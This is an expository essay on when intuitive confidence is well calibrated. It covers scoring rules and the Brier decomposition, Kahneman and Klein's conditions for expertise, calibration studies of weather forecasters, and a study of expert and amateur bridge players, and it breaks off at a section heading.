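# When intuitive confidence is well calibrated

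## What calibrated confidence is, and the conditions proposed for it

Intuitive confidence is the sureness that comes with a quick judgment. A pediatric nurse may look at an infant and feel certain that it is falling ill, or a trader may look at a chart and feel certain that a share will rise. Some people are right about as often as their confidence suggests, and others are right far less often. Psychologists call confidence calibrated when it matches how often the person is right. For example, if a person's confidence is calibrated, about 70% of the things to which they give a probability of 70% turn out to be true.

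The common explanation for the difference is the setting. People learn how far to trust their hunches only when events follow regular patterns and they find out quickly and clearly whether they were right. Weather forecasting is the usual example of a setting that meets these conditions, and share picking of one that doesn't. Whether this explanation is correct matters because people also hold strong hunches about events with no track record, such as what AI systems far more capable than today's would do to the world. If it is correct, those hunches deserve little trust, however clever the people who hold them. But psychologists developed the explanation mainly to account for skill, and a judge can be calibrated without being skilled, and vice versa.

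### What the studies measure

The statistician A. P. Dawid gave the classic definition in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster who assigns probabilities to one event after another is well calibrated if, in the long run, 30% of the events he gave a 30% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability he uses.

Calibration is therefore a property of a collection of judgments. Rain after a single 30% forecast doesn't show whether the forecaster is calibrated, since it should rain after three in ten such forecasts. A small collection shows little more. If a perfectly calibrated person gives 70% to ten statements, the most likely number to prove true is seven, but five or nine would not be unusual. With enough judgments, one can draw a calibration curve, a graph with the stated probability along the bottom and the share that proved true up the side. A calibrated person's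 curve follows the diagonal.

Researchers cannot measure the feeling of confidence directly. They ask people to report it as a number or a word such as "likely", so their findings about calibration describe those reports. When someone's numbers are too high, the feeling may be stronger than the evidence supports, or the feeling may be reasonable and the person may be bad at turning it into a percentage.

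Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) argued that poor translation of feelings into numbers cannot fully explain miscalibration. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had already trained people to give better probabilities, but the improvement did not carry over to questions with different content, even though people answered them on the same kind of scale. If people had merely learned to use the scale, the improvement should have carried over. Koriat and his colleagues suspected that people who lean towards an answer then rely more on the considerations for it than on those against it, either while searching memory or while reviewing the evidence afterwards. That would inflate the feeling as well as the number. The argument does not show how much each source contributes, so a finding that some group "is overconfident" is strictly a finding about the numbers its members gave.

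Holding a belief to this standard is also odd. On the Bayesian view a probability expresses a person's degree of belief, and Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, point out that such a belief has no objective counterpart to match. Researchers took relative frequencies from elsewhere and made them the standard. Teddy Seidenfeld, in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, likewise treats calibration as one candidate among many for measuring how good a set of forecasts is. The argument for using frequencies is that internal consistency is too easy to achieve. Dawid proved that anyone whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, must expect to be well calibrated. This includes coherent people with dreadful records, and one needs the outcomes to tell them from the others.

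Overconfidence means giving probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than one's record of being right warrants. In a 1977 experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, described in the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, people judged whether each of twelve children's drawings came from Europe or Asia and gave the probability that their answer was correct. They got 53% right. Across this series of experiments, people were 65 to 70% confident but right about half the time. Giving a probability of 50% for every drawing would have been almost perfectly calibrated and would have required no knowledge of children's drawings. The gap can be similar at higher levels of confidence. According to Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, people who say they are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

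Moore and Healy's *Trouble With Overconfidence* distinguishes three senses of overconfidence, which are overestimation (thinking one did better than one did), overplacement (thinking one did better than other people) and overprecision (being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate). Overprecision is closest to the definition above and seems to be the most persistent of the three.

Overconfidence varies, so it can't be corrected by subtracting a fixed amount. Studies of general knowledge have repeatedly found that it grows as the questions get harder, which is known as the hard-easy effect. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting built a theory that specifies when overconfidence should appear, vanish and reverse. They also predicted that people's confidence in single answers would differ systematically from their estimates of how many answers they got right, even though the two questions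 look equivalent. Whether a person appears overconfident may therefore depend on which question a researcher asks.

### Being calibrated and being accurate

The standard measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and somebody who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

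The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose an event's chance is p and the forecaster says q. Her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

She can't change p(1 − p). The other term reaches its minimum, zero, when q equals p, so reporting a higher or lower number can only worsen her expected score. Statisticians call any scoring rule with this property proper, and Brier's is one of many. Foster and Hart (2026) proved in *Proper Calibeating* that a forecaster who is calibrated in the classic sense, which rests on the squared-error score, is also calibrated under every bounded proper rule, so the choice among them matters little in deciding who is calibrated.

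Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 that the Brier score breaks into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calculation starts by grouping the forecasts by the probability the forecaster gave. The calibration error is the squared gap between that probability and the share of events in the group that happened, averaged over all forecasts so that larger groups count for more. Resolution is the same kind of average, but it uses the gap between each group's share and the base rate, which is how often the event happens over all cases. It is large when the forecaster has given different probabilities to cases that then turn out differently. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the events.

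Two judges forecast rain over the same 100 days, 30 of them rainy. Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210 for both. Judge A knows only the local base rate and says 30% every morning. Judge B looks at the sky. On 30 days she says 90%, and it rains on 21 of them. On the other 70 she says 10%, and it rains on 9.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
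| Judge B | 0.013 | 0.069 | 0.210 | 0.154 |

Judge A is perfectly calibrated, since it rained on exactly 30% of the days he gave 30%, but his forecasts don't help anyone choose a dry day. Judge B is overconfident. When she says 90%, it rains 70% of the time, and when she says 10%, it rains about 13% of the time. She still scores a good deal better than Judge A because, unlike him, she can tell wet days from dry ones.

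Judge B's fault is also easier to correct. Zhu and Ebert, specialists in forecast verification, note that statistical adjustments can always correct calibration, which they call by the meteorologists' term "reliability", but cannot improve resolution. Someone with Judge B's record could replace her 90% forecasts with 70% and her 10% forecasts with 13%, which would lower her score to about 0.141. The same method can't help Judge A, because he says 30% every day and any replacement would also be the same every day.

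A report that a profession is well or badly calibrated does not show whether its members know anything about the individual case.

### Conditions for skilled intuition

The usual reference for when to trust a hunch is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, which Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published in 2009 after several years of trying to find out where they disagreed. Kahneman, a psychologist, had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuitive judgment went wrong, while Klein had spent much of his studying people such as fire commanders, whose intuitive judgment was often right. They report that they had expected to differ on many things but agreed on most of them.

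Kahneman and Klein start from the definition of Herbert Simon, who had studied chess masters, that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation brings up something the expert has stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. This differs little in principle from noticing that a friend looks tired. The fire commanders Klein studied seldom compared options. They typically thought of one course of action, imagined carrying it out, and acted if they foresaw no problems. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot infants developing dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. When interviewers took them through particular incidents, the nurses described a range of cues. Some were not yet in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

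If intuition is recognition, it depends on Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, that there is something to recognise and that the person has had a chance to learn it. They call an environment high-validity when stable relationships hold between identifiable cues and later events, or between cues and the results of possible actions. For example, a burning building that is about to collapse very likely gives early signs of it, whether or not a given firefighter can name them. A high-validity environment can still involve a lot of chance. Poker counts as high-validity because good play reliably improves the odds, though good players still lose many hands.

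The opportunity to learn consists of prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. The amount of practice needed depends on the task. By one estimate, chess masters need 10,000 hours, while a small child needs far fewer than thousands of examples to tell dogs from cats.

Environments at the far end, which Kahneman and Klein call zero-validity, have outcomes that are effectively unpredictable. Their examples are the future prices of individual shares and long-term political forecasts. They argue on theoretical grounds that if public information predicted a rise in a share's price, buyers would already have pushed the price up. For politics, they cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, and they offer a thought experiment about how the twentieth century might have gone had Hitler, Stalin and Mao been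 born female.

The political case is weaker because experts who fail to beat novices may have no usable cues, or may be missing cues that exist. If we judge an environment's validity by the success of the people in it, the claim that experts succeed in valid environments becomes circular. Kahneman and Klein avoid this, at least in theory, by requiring that valid cues be specifiable in principle, whether or not anybody uses them. In practice, few people who invoke the two conditions have such a specification.

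Regularity can also mislead. Robin Hogarth called environments "wicked" if people draw the wrong lesson from the feedback they get there. In his example, a physician felt patients' tongues for signs of typhoid with unwashed hands, infecting them and making his own predictions come true. Fast, vivid feedback makes such errors harder to unlearn.

Kahneman and Klein claimed little originality for these ideas, and their closest forerunner was James Shanteau. He reviewed the evidence on many occupations and found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Experts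 did better, he concluded, on tasks with predictable outcomes and available feedback. They also did better when the thing they were judging did not change, which Kahneman and Klein did not adopt as a separate condition. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, used this to explain why researchers disagreed so much about experts in general. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied people who deal with static problems, such as physicists.

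His lists show only who performs well. They have no data on whether a stockbroker who reports 60% confidence is right 60% of the time, so they aren't evidence about calibration, although people often cite them as if they were.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this mix of skill and lack of skill within a profession fractionated expertise, and think it is normal among professionals. An auditor may be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but much less so with indications of fraud. A financial analyst may judge well whether a firm will prosper but have no ability to judge whether its shares are underpriced. The analyst does both tasks in the same office, with the same vocabulary and most of the same source material, so neither the analyst nor the client can easily see where the skill stops.

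Even when both conditions seem to hold, people may not develop skill. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn which young players would succeed, but by Michael Lewis's account, which Kahneman and Klein cite, they kept giving too much weight to players' appearance. The scouts' feedback may have been slower or less clear than it appeared. Alternatively, the two conditions may be necessary but not sufficient, and Kahneman and Klein themselves add "sufficient talent".

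### Why feeling sure is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein advise against relying on how sure an expert feels instead of examining the environment. In their view, people cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition came from long experience or from a shortcut, because both come to mind in the same way, as a single answer.

The shortcuts can be very convincing. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs five cents, but nearly everyone thinks of ten. A moment's checking would reveal the mistake, yet in studies by Shane Frederick about half the students at top American universities gave the wrong answer, as did up to 90% at less selective ones. In another example, people are told that Julie, a graduating student, read fluently at the age of four, and are asked to guess her grade average. Most immediately think of one about as impressive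 as her early reading. Early reading predicts grades only weakly, so a sensible guess would be much closer to the average student's. People have answered an easier question, how precocious Julie was, and used that answer to guess her grades.

Kahneman and Klein argue that how sure people feel depends largely on the internal consistency of their information rather than its quality. Evidence that all points the same way makes a good story, which feels true. Five reports that repeat one unreliable rumour are more consistent than five independent reports of which one dissents, but they are much weaker evidence. Evidence that is both redundant and flimsy therefore tends to produce too much confidence.

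As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but he remained just as confident about the next candidate. He named this the illusion of validity. The case counts against the view that feedback is enough to calibrate confidence, although the feedback he received was about the assessments in general, while he was judging a particular person with a particular story each time.

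Klein's experience was different, and the joint paper allows for it. The weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists he knew typically declined to give judgments outside their competence, and knew who would be better informed. Kahneman and Klein associate this restraint with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Their thesis is that an outsider cannot use confidence as the test, because people who lack skill will also feel sure. They do not claim that confidence is uninformative for everyone.

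Unearned confidence can also survive, and even grow, through experience. In 1978 Einhorn and Hogarth published a formal model of how this happens, which their 1981 review summarises. People usually act on their favourable judgments and see the results, but they never learn how the options they rejected would have turned out. An employer, for example, cannot observe how rejected applicants would have performed. Whether the hired applicants do well depends partly on the employer's judgment, but also on how many applicants were good to begin with, how selective the employer was, and how much being hired helped them.

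In a hypothetical case, 80 of 100 applicants would do well in a job, and a manager with no ability to pick among them hires 20. Sixteen of the 20 should do well, but the firm trains and encourages its new staff, and the figure rises to 18. The manager has been right about nine in ten of his hires, but he doesn't know that 64 of the 80 people he turned away would also have done well, even without the training. Einhorn and Hogarth found that people could gain and keep confidence in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions like these.

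The manager is perfectly calibrated about his hires if he gives each one a 90% chance of success, because 90% of them do succeed. But he is wrong to credit that success rate to his judgment of people. If he also thinks the rejected applicants had only a 20% chance, he is badly miscalibrated about them, and no outcome will correct him because he never sees how they would have done in the job.

### Skill and calibration need different things

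People often cite Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skill as conditions for calibration, but inferring calibration from skill needs more care than it usually gets.

In Murphy's terms, an environment without valid cues limits resolution. If nothing observable in the morning separates wet days from dry ones, no forecaster can usefully give them different probabilities, and the best available Brier score is Judge A's 0.210. Judge A is still calibrated, because he knows how often it rains and doesn't claim to know more than that. An unpredictable environment therefore prevents skill without necessarily causing overconfidence.

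Judge C has no more cues to the weather than Judge A, but forecasts as boldly as Judge B. He says 90% on 30 days and 10% on 70. Since his choice of days has no connection with the weather, it rains on 30% of each group. His resolution is zero, like Judge A's. His calibration error is 0.136 and his Brier score is 0.346, far worse than if he had said 50% every day. Judges A and C face the same environment with the same lack of skill, and differ only in the probabilities they state. Kahneman and Klein explain in detail why some stock pickers behave like Judge C: they mistake a coherent story for knowledge and a lucky run for ability, and their real skill at a related task seems to extend to this one. These reasons concern people and their records, and the unpredictability of share prices is only the condition under which they do harm.

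A forecaster can also discriminate perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose she says 60% before every rainy day and 40% before every dry one. A listener who noticed the pattern could predict the weather without error. Yet her calibration error and Brier score are both 0.16, and that Brier score is slightly worse than the overconfident Judge B's. Years of practice in a high-validity environment might produce someone like this if the practice never involved stating a probability. A fire commander, for example, learns whether the floor held, but not whether his "probably" means 60% or 95%, because nobody asks him for a number.

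Lending shows how predictions can be calibrated without much skill. Kahneman and Klein class predicting loan defaults as a low-validity task, partly because so few borrowers default, and note that statistical formulas have largely replaced loan officers at it, with clear gains. Formulas generally do well on such tasks. In a review of 136 comparisons with human judges, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, formulas did better in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. Kahneman and Klein attribute much of this to consistency, since a formula applies weak cues the same way every time. A formula fitted to past loans also gives each applicant roughly the default rate of similar past applicants, so its percentages can be about right even though it will often be wrong about who defaults. Such a formula can therefore be calibrated like Judge A and have a little of Judge B's resolution.

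To be calibrated, Judge A still needs a base rate, which requires a class of past cases to count and some assurance that the future will resemble them. If the climate shifted and it rained on 50 of the next 100 days, his 30% would carry a calibration error of 0.04, and he could not know this until those days had passed. Einhorn and Hogarth make this point in criticizing researchers who fault people for predictions that stray too far from the average. If a company's heavy losses are a bad draw from a stable process, one should expect a more ordinary next year, but one should expect worse if they are a sign that management is deteriorating. The right forecast depends on whether the process has changed, which cannot be determined from the past average. A base rate is even harder to find for an event that has never happened, because someone must first decide what kind of event it is.

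Explaining why one profession is calibrated and another isn't requires looking at both how predictable its subject is and the record its members learn from, starting with whether the items in that record are related. Gideon Keren, who studied bridge players, called items related when the judgments are similar enough that a person can learn from the outcome of one how to make the next. A thousand forecasts of rain at one airport are related in this way, but answering a thousand trivia questions on different subjects may teach a person very little about how to answer another.

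Another condition is keeping a tally, because calibration concerns frequencies, and a person who remembers outcomes one at a time has no frequencies to check. Einhorn and Hogarth report evidence that people remember how many times something happened, but not the proportion of occasions on which it happened. Turning the count into a probability also requires attending to the times when it didn't happen, an extra burden on memory that people tend to avoid. Someone who recalls six correct hunches but hasn't counted all their hunches can't tell whether "90% sure" was right. A written record of stated probabilities and results supplies the missing total.

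Another consideration is whether the feedback is complete. A weather forecaster finds out whether it rained, whether she said 10% or 90%. In many occupations, however, the judgment determines which outcomes people see. An employer follows the careers only of the people she hired, and a lender who turns down an applicant never learns whether he would have repaid.

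## Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters' confidence is unusually easy to check because they publish probabilities every day. In the United States this began in 1955, when the Travelers Weather Service, a private forecaster in Hartford, Connecticut, started giving the chance of rain as a percentage. The National Weather Service followed in Los Angeles in 1956, San Francisco in 1957, and nationwide in 1965, according to *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975). Some forecasters and members of the public resisted at first, but by the early 1970s both groups seemed to consider the percentages an important part of the forecast.

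Much of the evidence on these forecasters comes from Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who split the Brier score into parts, and Robert Winkler of Indiana University's business school. In the 1970s they ran experiments in government forecast offices with experienced forecasters working their ordinary shifts.

### Rain

Between November 1972 and March 1973, 14 forecasters in St. Louis took part in a study by Winkler and Murphy. On 257 occasions they gave the chance of rain for each of the next three 12-hour periods, which made 771 sets of forecasts. Each set included the chance of rain at five particular gauges and the average chance across the metropolitan area. Winkler and Murphy found these forecasts quite well calibrated and accurate.

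The calibration curves from Great Falls, Montana, and from Seattle were rougher. Murphy and Winkler (1973) conceded in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* that the overall fit to the diagonal looked quite poor, but many points on the curves rested on only a few forecasts. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reviewed the Weather Service's everyday forecasts together with the experiments and concluded that forecasters could reliably state probabilities for both rain and temperature.

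A much larger set of forecasts comes from the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster. Bickel and Kim, in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected 169,163 rain forecasts that it published on its website for 42 American locations between November 2004 and January 2006. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but lower ones were not, which may have more to do with the company's software than with its forecasters' judgment.

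Bickel and Kim also calculated a skill score, which is the percentage by which a set of forecasts improves on the Brier score of someone who always states the base rate. Judge B, the overconfident forecaster who could tell wet days from dry ones, would have a skill score of about 27%. The Weather Channel scored 36% on its same-day forecasts and 32% on its next-day forecasts. For comparison, Bickel and Kim cite the score of about 31% that Murphy and Winkler found for a sample of National Weather Service forecasts.

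### Temperature

Temperature is in one way a better test, because the forecasters did not routinely attach probabilities to it. They normally gave a single figure, or a range without saying how likely it was to be right. In *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler (1975) asked two forecasters in Denver and three in Milwaukee for ranges with a stated probability.

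The forecaster first named a temperature that the day's high (or the night's low) was equally likely to be above or below. He then split the range below that temperature into two equally likely parts, and split the lower part again. Finally, he split the range above it in the same way, this time splitting the upper part again. These cut-points gave him one range that should contain the actual temperature half the time and a wider one that should do so three-quarters of the time.

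| | Forecasts | Temperature fell in the 50% range | Temperature fell in the 75% range | Average width of the 50% range | Average width using past records alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | 132 | 45.5% | 73.5% | 6.2°F | 14.8°F |
| Milwaukee | 432 | 53.9% | 79.4% | 5.9°F | 14.5°F |

The Denver figures differ from 50% and 75% by amounts that chance could easily produce, and the Milwaukee ranges were, if anything, slightly too wide. The last column is based on ranges that Murphy and Winkler built from the previous five years' temperatures for the same month. Those ranges were more than twice as wide as the forecasters', so the forecasters did not achieve their calibration by giving vague ranges.

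Two other forecasters in each office estimated the probability of a given range instead of choosing the range for a given probability. Murphy and Winkler set the range at 5°F or 9°F around each forecaster's central estimate. These forecasters were overconfident. In Denver, they gave the 5°F range an average probability of 60%, but it contained the temperature 46% of the time. They gave the 9°F range 80%, but it contained the temperature 66% of the time. The gaps were smaller in Milwaukee, where they gave the 5°F range 47% and the 9°F range 72%, and the ranges contained the temperature 40% and 66% of the time.

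With so few people in each group, the difference may be due to the individual forecasters or to how the question was asked. Forecasters who adjust the ends of a range work in degrees, and they have seen for years by how many degrees they tend to miss, while those who assign a percentage to a fixed range have to translate that experience into a unit they have never used for temperature.

The overconfident forecasters had some sense of which days were difficult, although their confidence was too high throughout. In Denver, their central estimate missed by 4.8°F on average when they gave the 5°F range a probability of 40%, and by about 3.3°F when they gave it 70%. In the well-calibrated Denver group, the width of the range was only weakly related to the size of the error. That group's calibration may therefore have come mostly from knowing how large their errors usually were, and less from knowing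 which days were harder to forecast.

### What the job supplies

A forecaster on the afternoon shift in St. Louis wrote down his probabilities at about four o'clock, such as a 30% chance of rain the following day. The Weather Service had defined the event as at least 0.01 inches of precipitation at a point in the forecast area, and in practice someone read the official gauge to see whether it had happened. Because the event was defined in advance, nobody could argue afterwards about what the forecast had referred to.

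A forecaster would know by the next evening whether the event had occurred, whatever probability he had given it. The busiest participant in St. Louis made forecasts for 159 periods in about four and a half months, a pace of more than 400 a year. At that rate, a forecaster who had stated probabilities for five years would have seen over 2,000 of them resolved, all for the same kind of event and mostly for the same place.

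The weather records also gave forecasters a base rate. At the five St. Louis gauges, their average probability was between 22% and 23%, and a forecaster who saw nothing distinctive in the charts could stay near the usual frequency for the season. Forecasters also wrote their probabilities down, so anyone could score them against the gauge readings. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* groups National Weather Service forecasters with expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers as people who get regular feedback on their judgments and show little or no overconfidence.

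The St. Louis experiment gives an example of what happens when forecasters lack some of this. The same 14 people estimated both the chance of rain at each gauge and the chance of rain at one or more of 20 gauges across the area. The second chance can't be lower than the chance at any single gauge, and is usually higher. Yet on 59 occasions they put it lower than their highest figure for a single gauge, and in 89% of cases they made the two equal. Rain fell somewhere in the area considerably more often than they predicted.

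The forecasters knew as much about the weather when they answered this question as when they answered the others. Murphy and Winkler blamed a misconception about what an area probability is, and a survey supports their explanation. Of almost 700 government forecasters, only 40.1% preferred the official definition of a rain probability, while 35.6% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area. The official observation came from one gauge, so the forecasters' daily work also gave them no running count of how often it rained somewhere in the area. Regular scoring would have exposed a misconception that could otherwise last for years.

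Scoring forecasts doesn't guarantee good calibration, at least among beginners. Decker's *Experiences with a Probabilistic Forecasting Game for Meteorology Students* analysed 6,688 rain forecasts that students at Rutgers University made in 2010 and 2011. The students forecast once or twice a week and received penalty points based on the Brier score. Their forecasts of 70% to 90% were quite reliable, but it rained 47% of the time when they forecast a 30% chance and 5% of the time when they forecast 0%.

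The students' calibration looked worse when the forecasts were split by location, because opposite biases had partly cancelled in the combined curve. At the university's weather station, rain followed only 12% of the 50% forecasts. At a second location, which the instructor chose for its difficulty, the students' probabilities were generally too low. Decker thinks the forecasts for the university station were too high partly because traces of rain didn't count there and the students hadn't adjusted for this. He suggested showing students their calibration curves during the season, but did not yet know whether this would help.

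There isn't enough evidence to conclude that professional forecasters are well calibrated because of their feedback. Murphy and Winkler listed forecasters' use of feedback among the subjects that still needed experiments. They compared the first and second halves of each forecaster's temperature forecasts in Denver and Milwaukee and found no sign of learning. The forecaster who seemed to do best had a year and a half of experience, the least of the nine, while the Denver forecasters averaged 26 years.

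These findings are compatible with feedback improving forecasters' calibration early in their careers. A year and a half of shifts provides hundreds of outcomes, and the young forecaster's university training was also the most recent. But daily rain forecasts combine a clear event, quick feedback, many cases and a known base rate, so it is unclear from their success which of these matters most. Meteorologists' forecasts that lack one or two of these features are more informative.

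### How intuitive the forecasts are

A forecaster who states a 70% chance of rain has usually looked at charts and computer output first. If he just copies a computer's probability, his calibration shows little about human confidence.

Murphy and Winkler tested how much forecasters relied on such guidance, with nine forecasters in Great Falls and six in Seattle. The guidance came from PEATMOS, a system that combined a physical model of the atmosphere with statistics on the weather that had followed the model's predictions, such as how often rain had fallen when the model predicted 80% humidity. Each forecaster first looked at all the other information and wrote down a probability, then looked at the PEATMOS probability and wrote down a second one, which became the official forecast.

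When PEATMOS gave a different probability from theirs, the forecasters moved on average about a fifth of the way towards it. At that rate, a forecaster who had said 30% would move to about 40% after seeing a PEATMOS forecast of 80%. These revisions barely changed the forecasters' scores. PEATMOS did slightly better than the forecasters in Great Falls and slightly worse in Seattle, so the Seattle forecasters had some reason to give it little weight.

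The experiment probably understates the influence of guidance, because the forecasters always saw PEATMOS last, after they had formed a view. Both offices were also in areas where mountains and other local features strongly affect rain, and PEATMOS didn't yet handle those effects well. Still, these forecasters could clearly produce a probability without seeing the one from PEATMOS. The temperature experiments are stronger evidence of this, because computer guidance for temperature then gave single values without probabilities, and the forecasters had to estimate the uncertainty themselves.

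Murphy and Winkler wrote that a forecaster "intuitively assimilates information from a variety of sources", and that hardly anyone understood how. This is intuition in the sense of judgment without an explicit formula, which differs from the quick hunch of a nurse or a fire commander. The forecasters in these experiments gave probabilities only after studying the data, and good calibration after half an hour with the charts doesn't imply good calibration at first glance.

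By the time of Bickel and Kim's study, the published rain probability reflected forecasters' feelings of confidence even less directly. The Weather Channel's forecasters received guidance from several kinds of computer system and did not set the probability themselves. They changed the description of the weather, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then adjusted the underlying figures just enough to fit the new description.

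Bickel and Kim credit the human forecasters with adding considerable skill, because forecasts up to six days ahead, where people intervened, were much better than forecasts for days seven to nine, where they rarely did. That comparison can't establish how much the people contributed, because nearer days are also easier for computers to forecast. A fair test would need the computer's forecasts for the same days before anyone had changed them, which Murphy and Winkler had in Great Falls and Seattle.

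The software may also explain the poor calibration of the Weather Channel's low probabilities. When the same-day forecast was 20%, it rained only 5.5% of the time. The system treated anything up to 29% as a dry forecast, and seems to have handled all the probabilities in that range in much the same way. A forecaster who changed the description to a dry one could leave 20% on the screen without ever having believed it, so the error would not show that he was overconfident or underconfident.

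### Where the same profession does less well

Rain is common, which makes errors easy to notice. If a forecaster says 60% when the true chance is 30%, then after 30 such forecasts she will have seen about nine wet days instead of 18. Hail and tornadoes are far rarer at any one place. If she says 2% when the true chance of a tornado is 1%, her probability is again twice what it should be, but after 300 forecasts she can expect about three tornadoes instead of six. A forecaster whose 2% was exactly right would see three or fewer about 15% of the time, so she could be wrong by a factor of two for years and have no good reason to suspect it. She gets feedback on each forecast as quickly as she does for rain, but she sees too few events to learn from. The record may also be incomplete, because a gauge catches the rain at night, but a brief tornado in open country is recorded only if somebody notices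 it.

Seasonal outlooks lack a stable base rate. The Climate Prediction Center, part of the National Weather Service, issues probabilities that a coming month or three-month season will be cool, near normal or warm, and that it will be dry, near normal or wet. Each category covers a third of the years in a past reference period. Forecasters consult several kinds of computer guidance, then use judgment to set the probabilities. *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks, 2000) compared four years of these outlooks, made from two weeks to just over a year ahead, with the weather that followed.

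The years 1995 to 1998 were warmer and wetter than the 1961 to 1990 reference period, but on average the forecasters still gave each category a probability close to one third. Their outlooks were therefore poorly calibrated, with a strong bias towards cold and dry conditions at every lead, and their overall scores were barely better than those from always forecasting one third. The outlooks still had what Murphy called resolution, because warmth did become more frequent when the forecasters raised its probability. This held for temperature at all leads, and the same was true of precipitation up to a few months ahead.

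The forecasters might have corrected the bias if they had recognised it, but their feedback was slow and limited. The outlook for a season a year away takes more than a year to check. Each month's 14 temperature maps covered 102 areas each, for a total of 1,428 area forecasts. These forecasts were not independent, because a map typically had no more than three major features and successive seasons overlapped. One warm winter could make hundreds of them right or wrong together. The forecasters could therefore learn far less from four years of outlooks than the number of forecasts suggests, and the climate could shift again while they were learning.

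The Weather Channel's longer-range forecasts failed for a different reason. The skill score fell from 24% at two days to 8% at five and 0.4% at seven. At eight days it was −12%, so the published forecasts did worse than always forecasting the base rate. The computer guidance gave a 60% chance of rain in about a quarter of all eight-day forecasts. At nine days, the website's probabilities ranged from 0% to 60%, but the frequency of rain after any given forecast ranged only from 12% to 32%.

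Weather cues become less useful over a week, but it rained on about 21% of the days, and a forecaster who copied Judge A and said 21% every time would have beaten the eight- and nine-day forecasts. The outcomes were available within days, and there were more than 15,000 forecasts at each lead time, but nobody compared the forecasts with the results and made the extreme ones more moderate. Since people rarely adjusted these forecasts, they are not evidence of overconfident forecasters, but they do show that abundant feedback does not improve forecasts if nobody uses it.

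All these cases concern the weather, and meteorology may simply attract careful people who would be well calibrated about anything. If so, the job itself explains little of their calibration. Testing forecasters on general-knowledge questions could help settle this, since general carefulness with probabilities should help there too. The St. Louis experiment already gives some reason to doubt this explanation, because the same people who were well calibrated about single gauges gave probabilities that were too low for the area as a whole.

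Forecasters' calibration seems to extend a little beyond the daily rain forecast. Forecasters in Denver and Milwaukee were also well calibrated when they gave temperature ranges, which they did not usually do. But they had been forecasting temperatures for years and could draw on a long record of their own errors. A meteorologist has no comparable record for judging how sure to be about an unrelated question, such as the date of a battle.

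## Expert and amateur bridge players

In *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (1987), Gideon Keren asked expert and amateur bridge players the same question about mostly the same cards, and only the experts were well calibrated. By contrast, the studies of weather forecasters don't show how well less expert people would have done with the same charts.

Bridge is a card game in which two pairs of partners bid against each other and then play 13 rounds, called tricks, with each player putting down one card per round. The winning bid, or contract, commits one player, the declarer, to taking at least a stated number of tricks. The opposing pair, the defenders, try to stop the declarer from reaching that number.

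After the bidding ended, Keren's Dutch experts and amateurs stated the probability that the declarer would make the contract. At that point a player has seen only her own 13 cards and has to infer the rest from the bids.

| | Experts | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 16 | 28 |
| Deals | 28 | 24 of the same 28 |
| Average stated probability minus share of contracts made | −4.6 points | +10.7 points |
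| Judgments of 100% | 2.5% of all judgments | over 29% of all judgments |
| Contracts made after a judgment of 100% | all | 78% |

The experts were slightly underconfident and the amateurs clearly overconfident. The amateurs claimed 100% certainty in 29% of their judgments, and the contract failed in 22% of those cases. These failures alone added over six points to their average overconfidence, more than half of the total.

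A player can have an average bias near zero and still be poorly calibrated, because opposite errors can cancel. For example, a player who says 20% when the chance is 40%, and 80% when it is 60%, could have no average bias but be badly overconfident. Reviewers have, however, generally judged the experts' calibration to be good. In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) list Keren's study with others on weather, interest rates and horse racing in which experts were very well calibrated. They contrast these with poor results for clinical psychologists and maize judges.

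### Caution or knowledge

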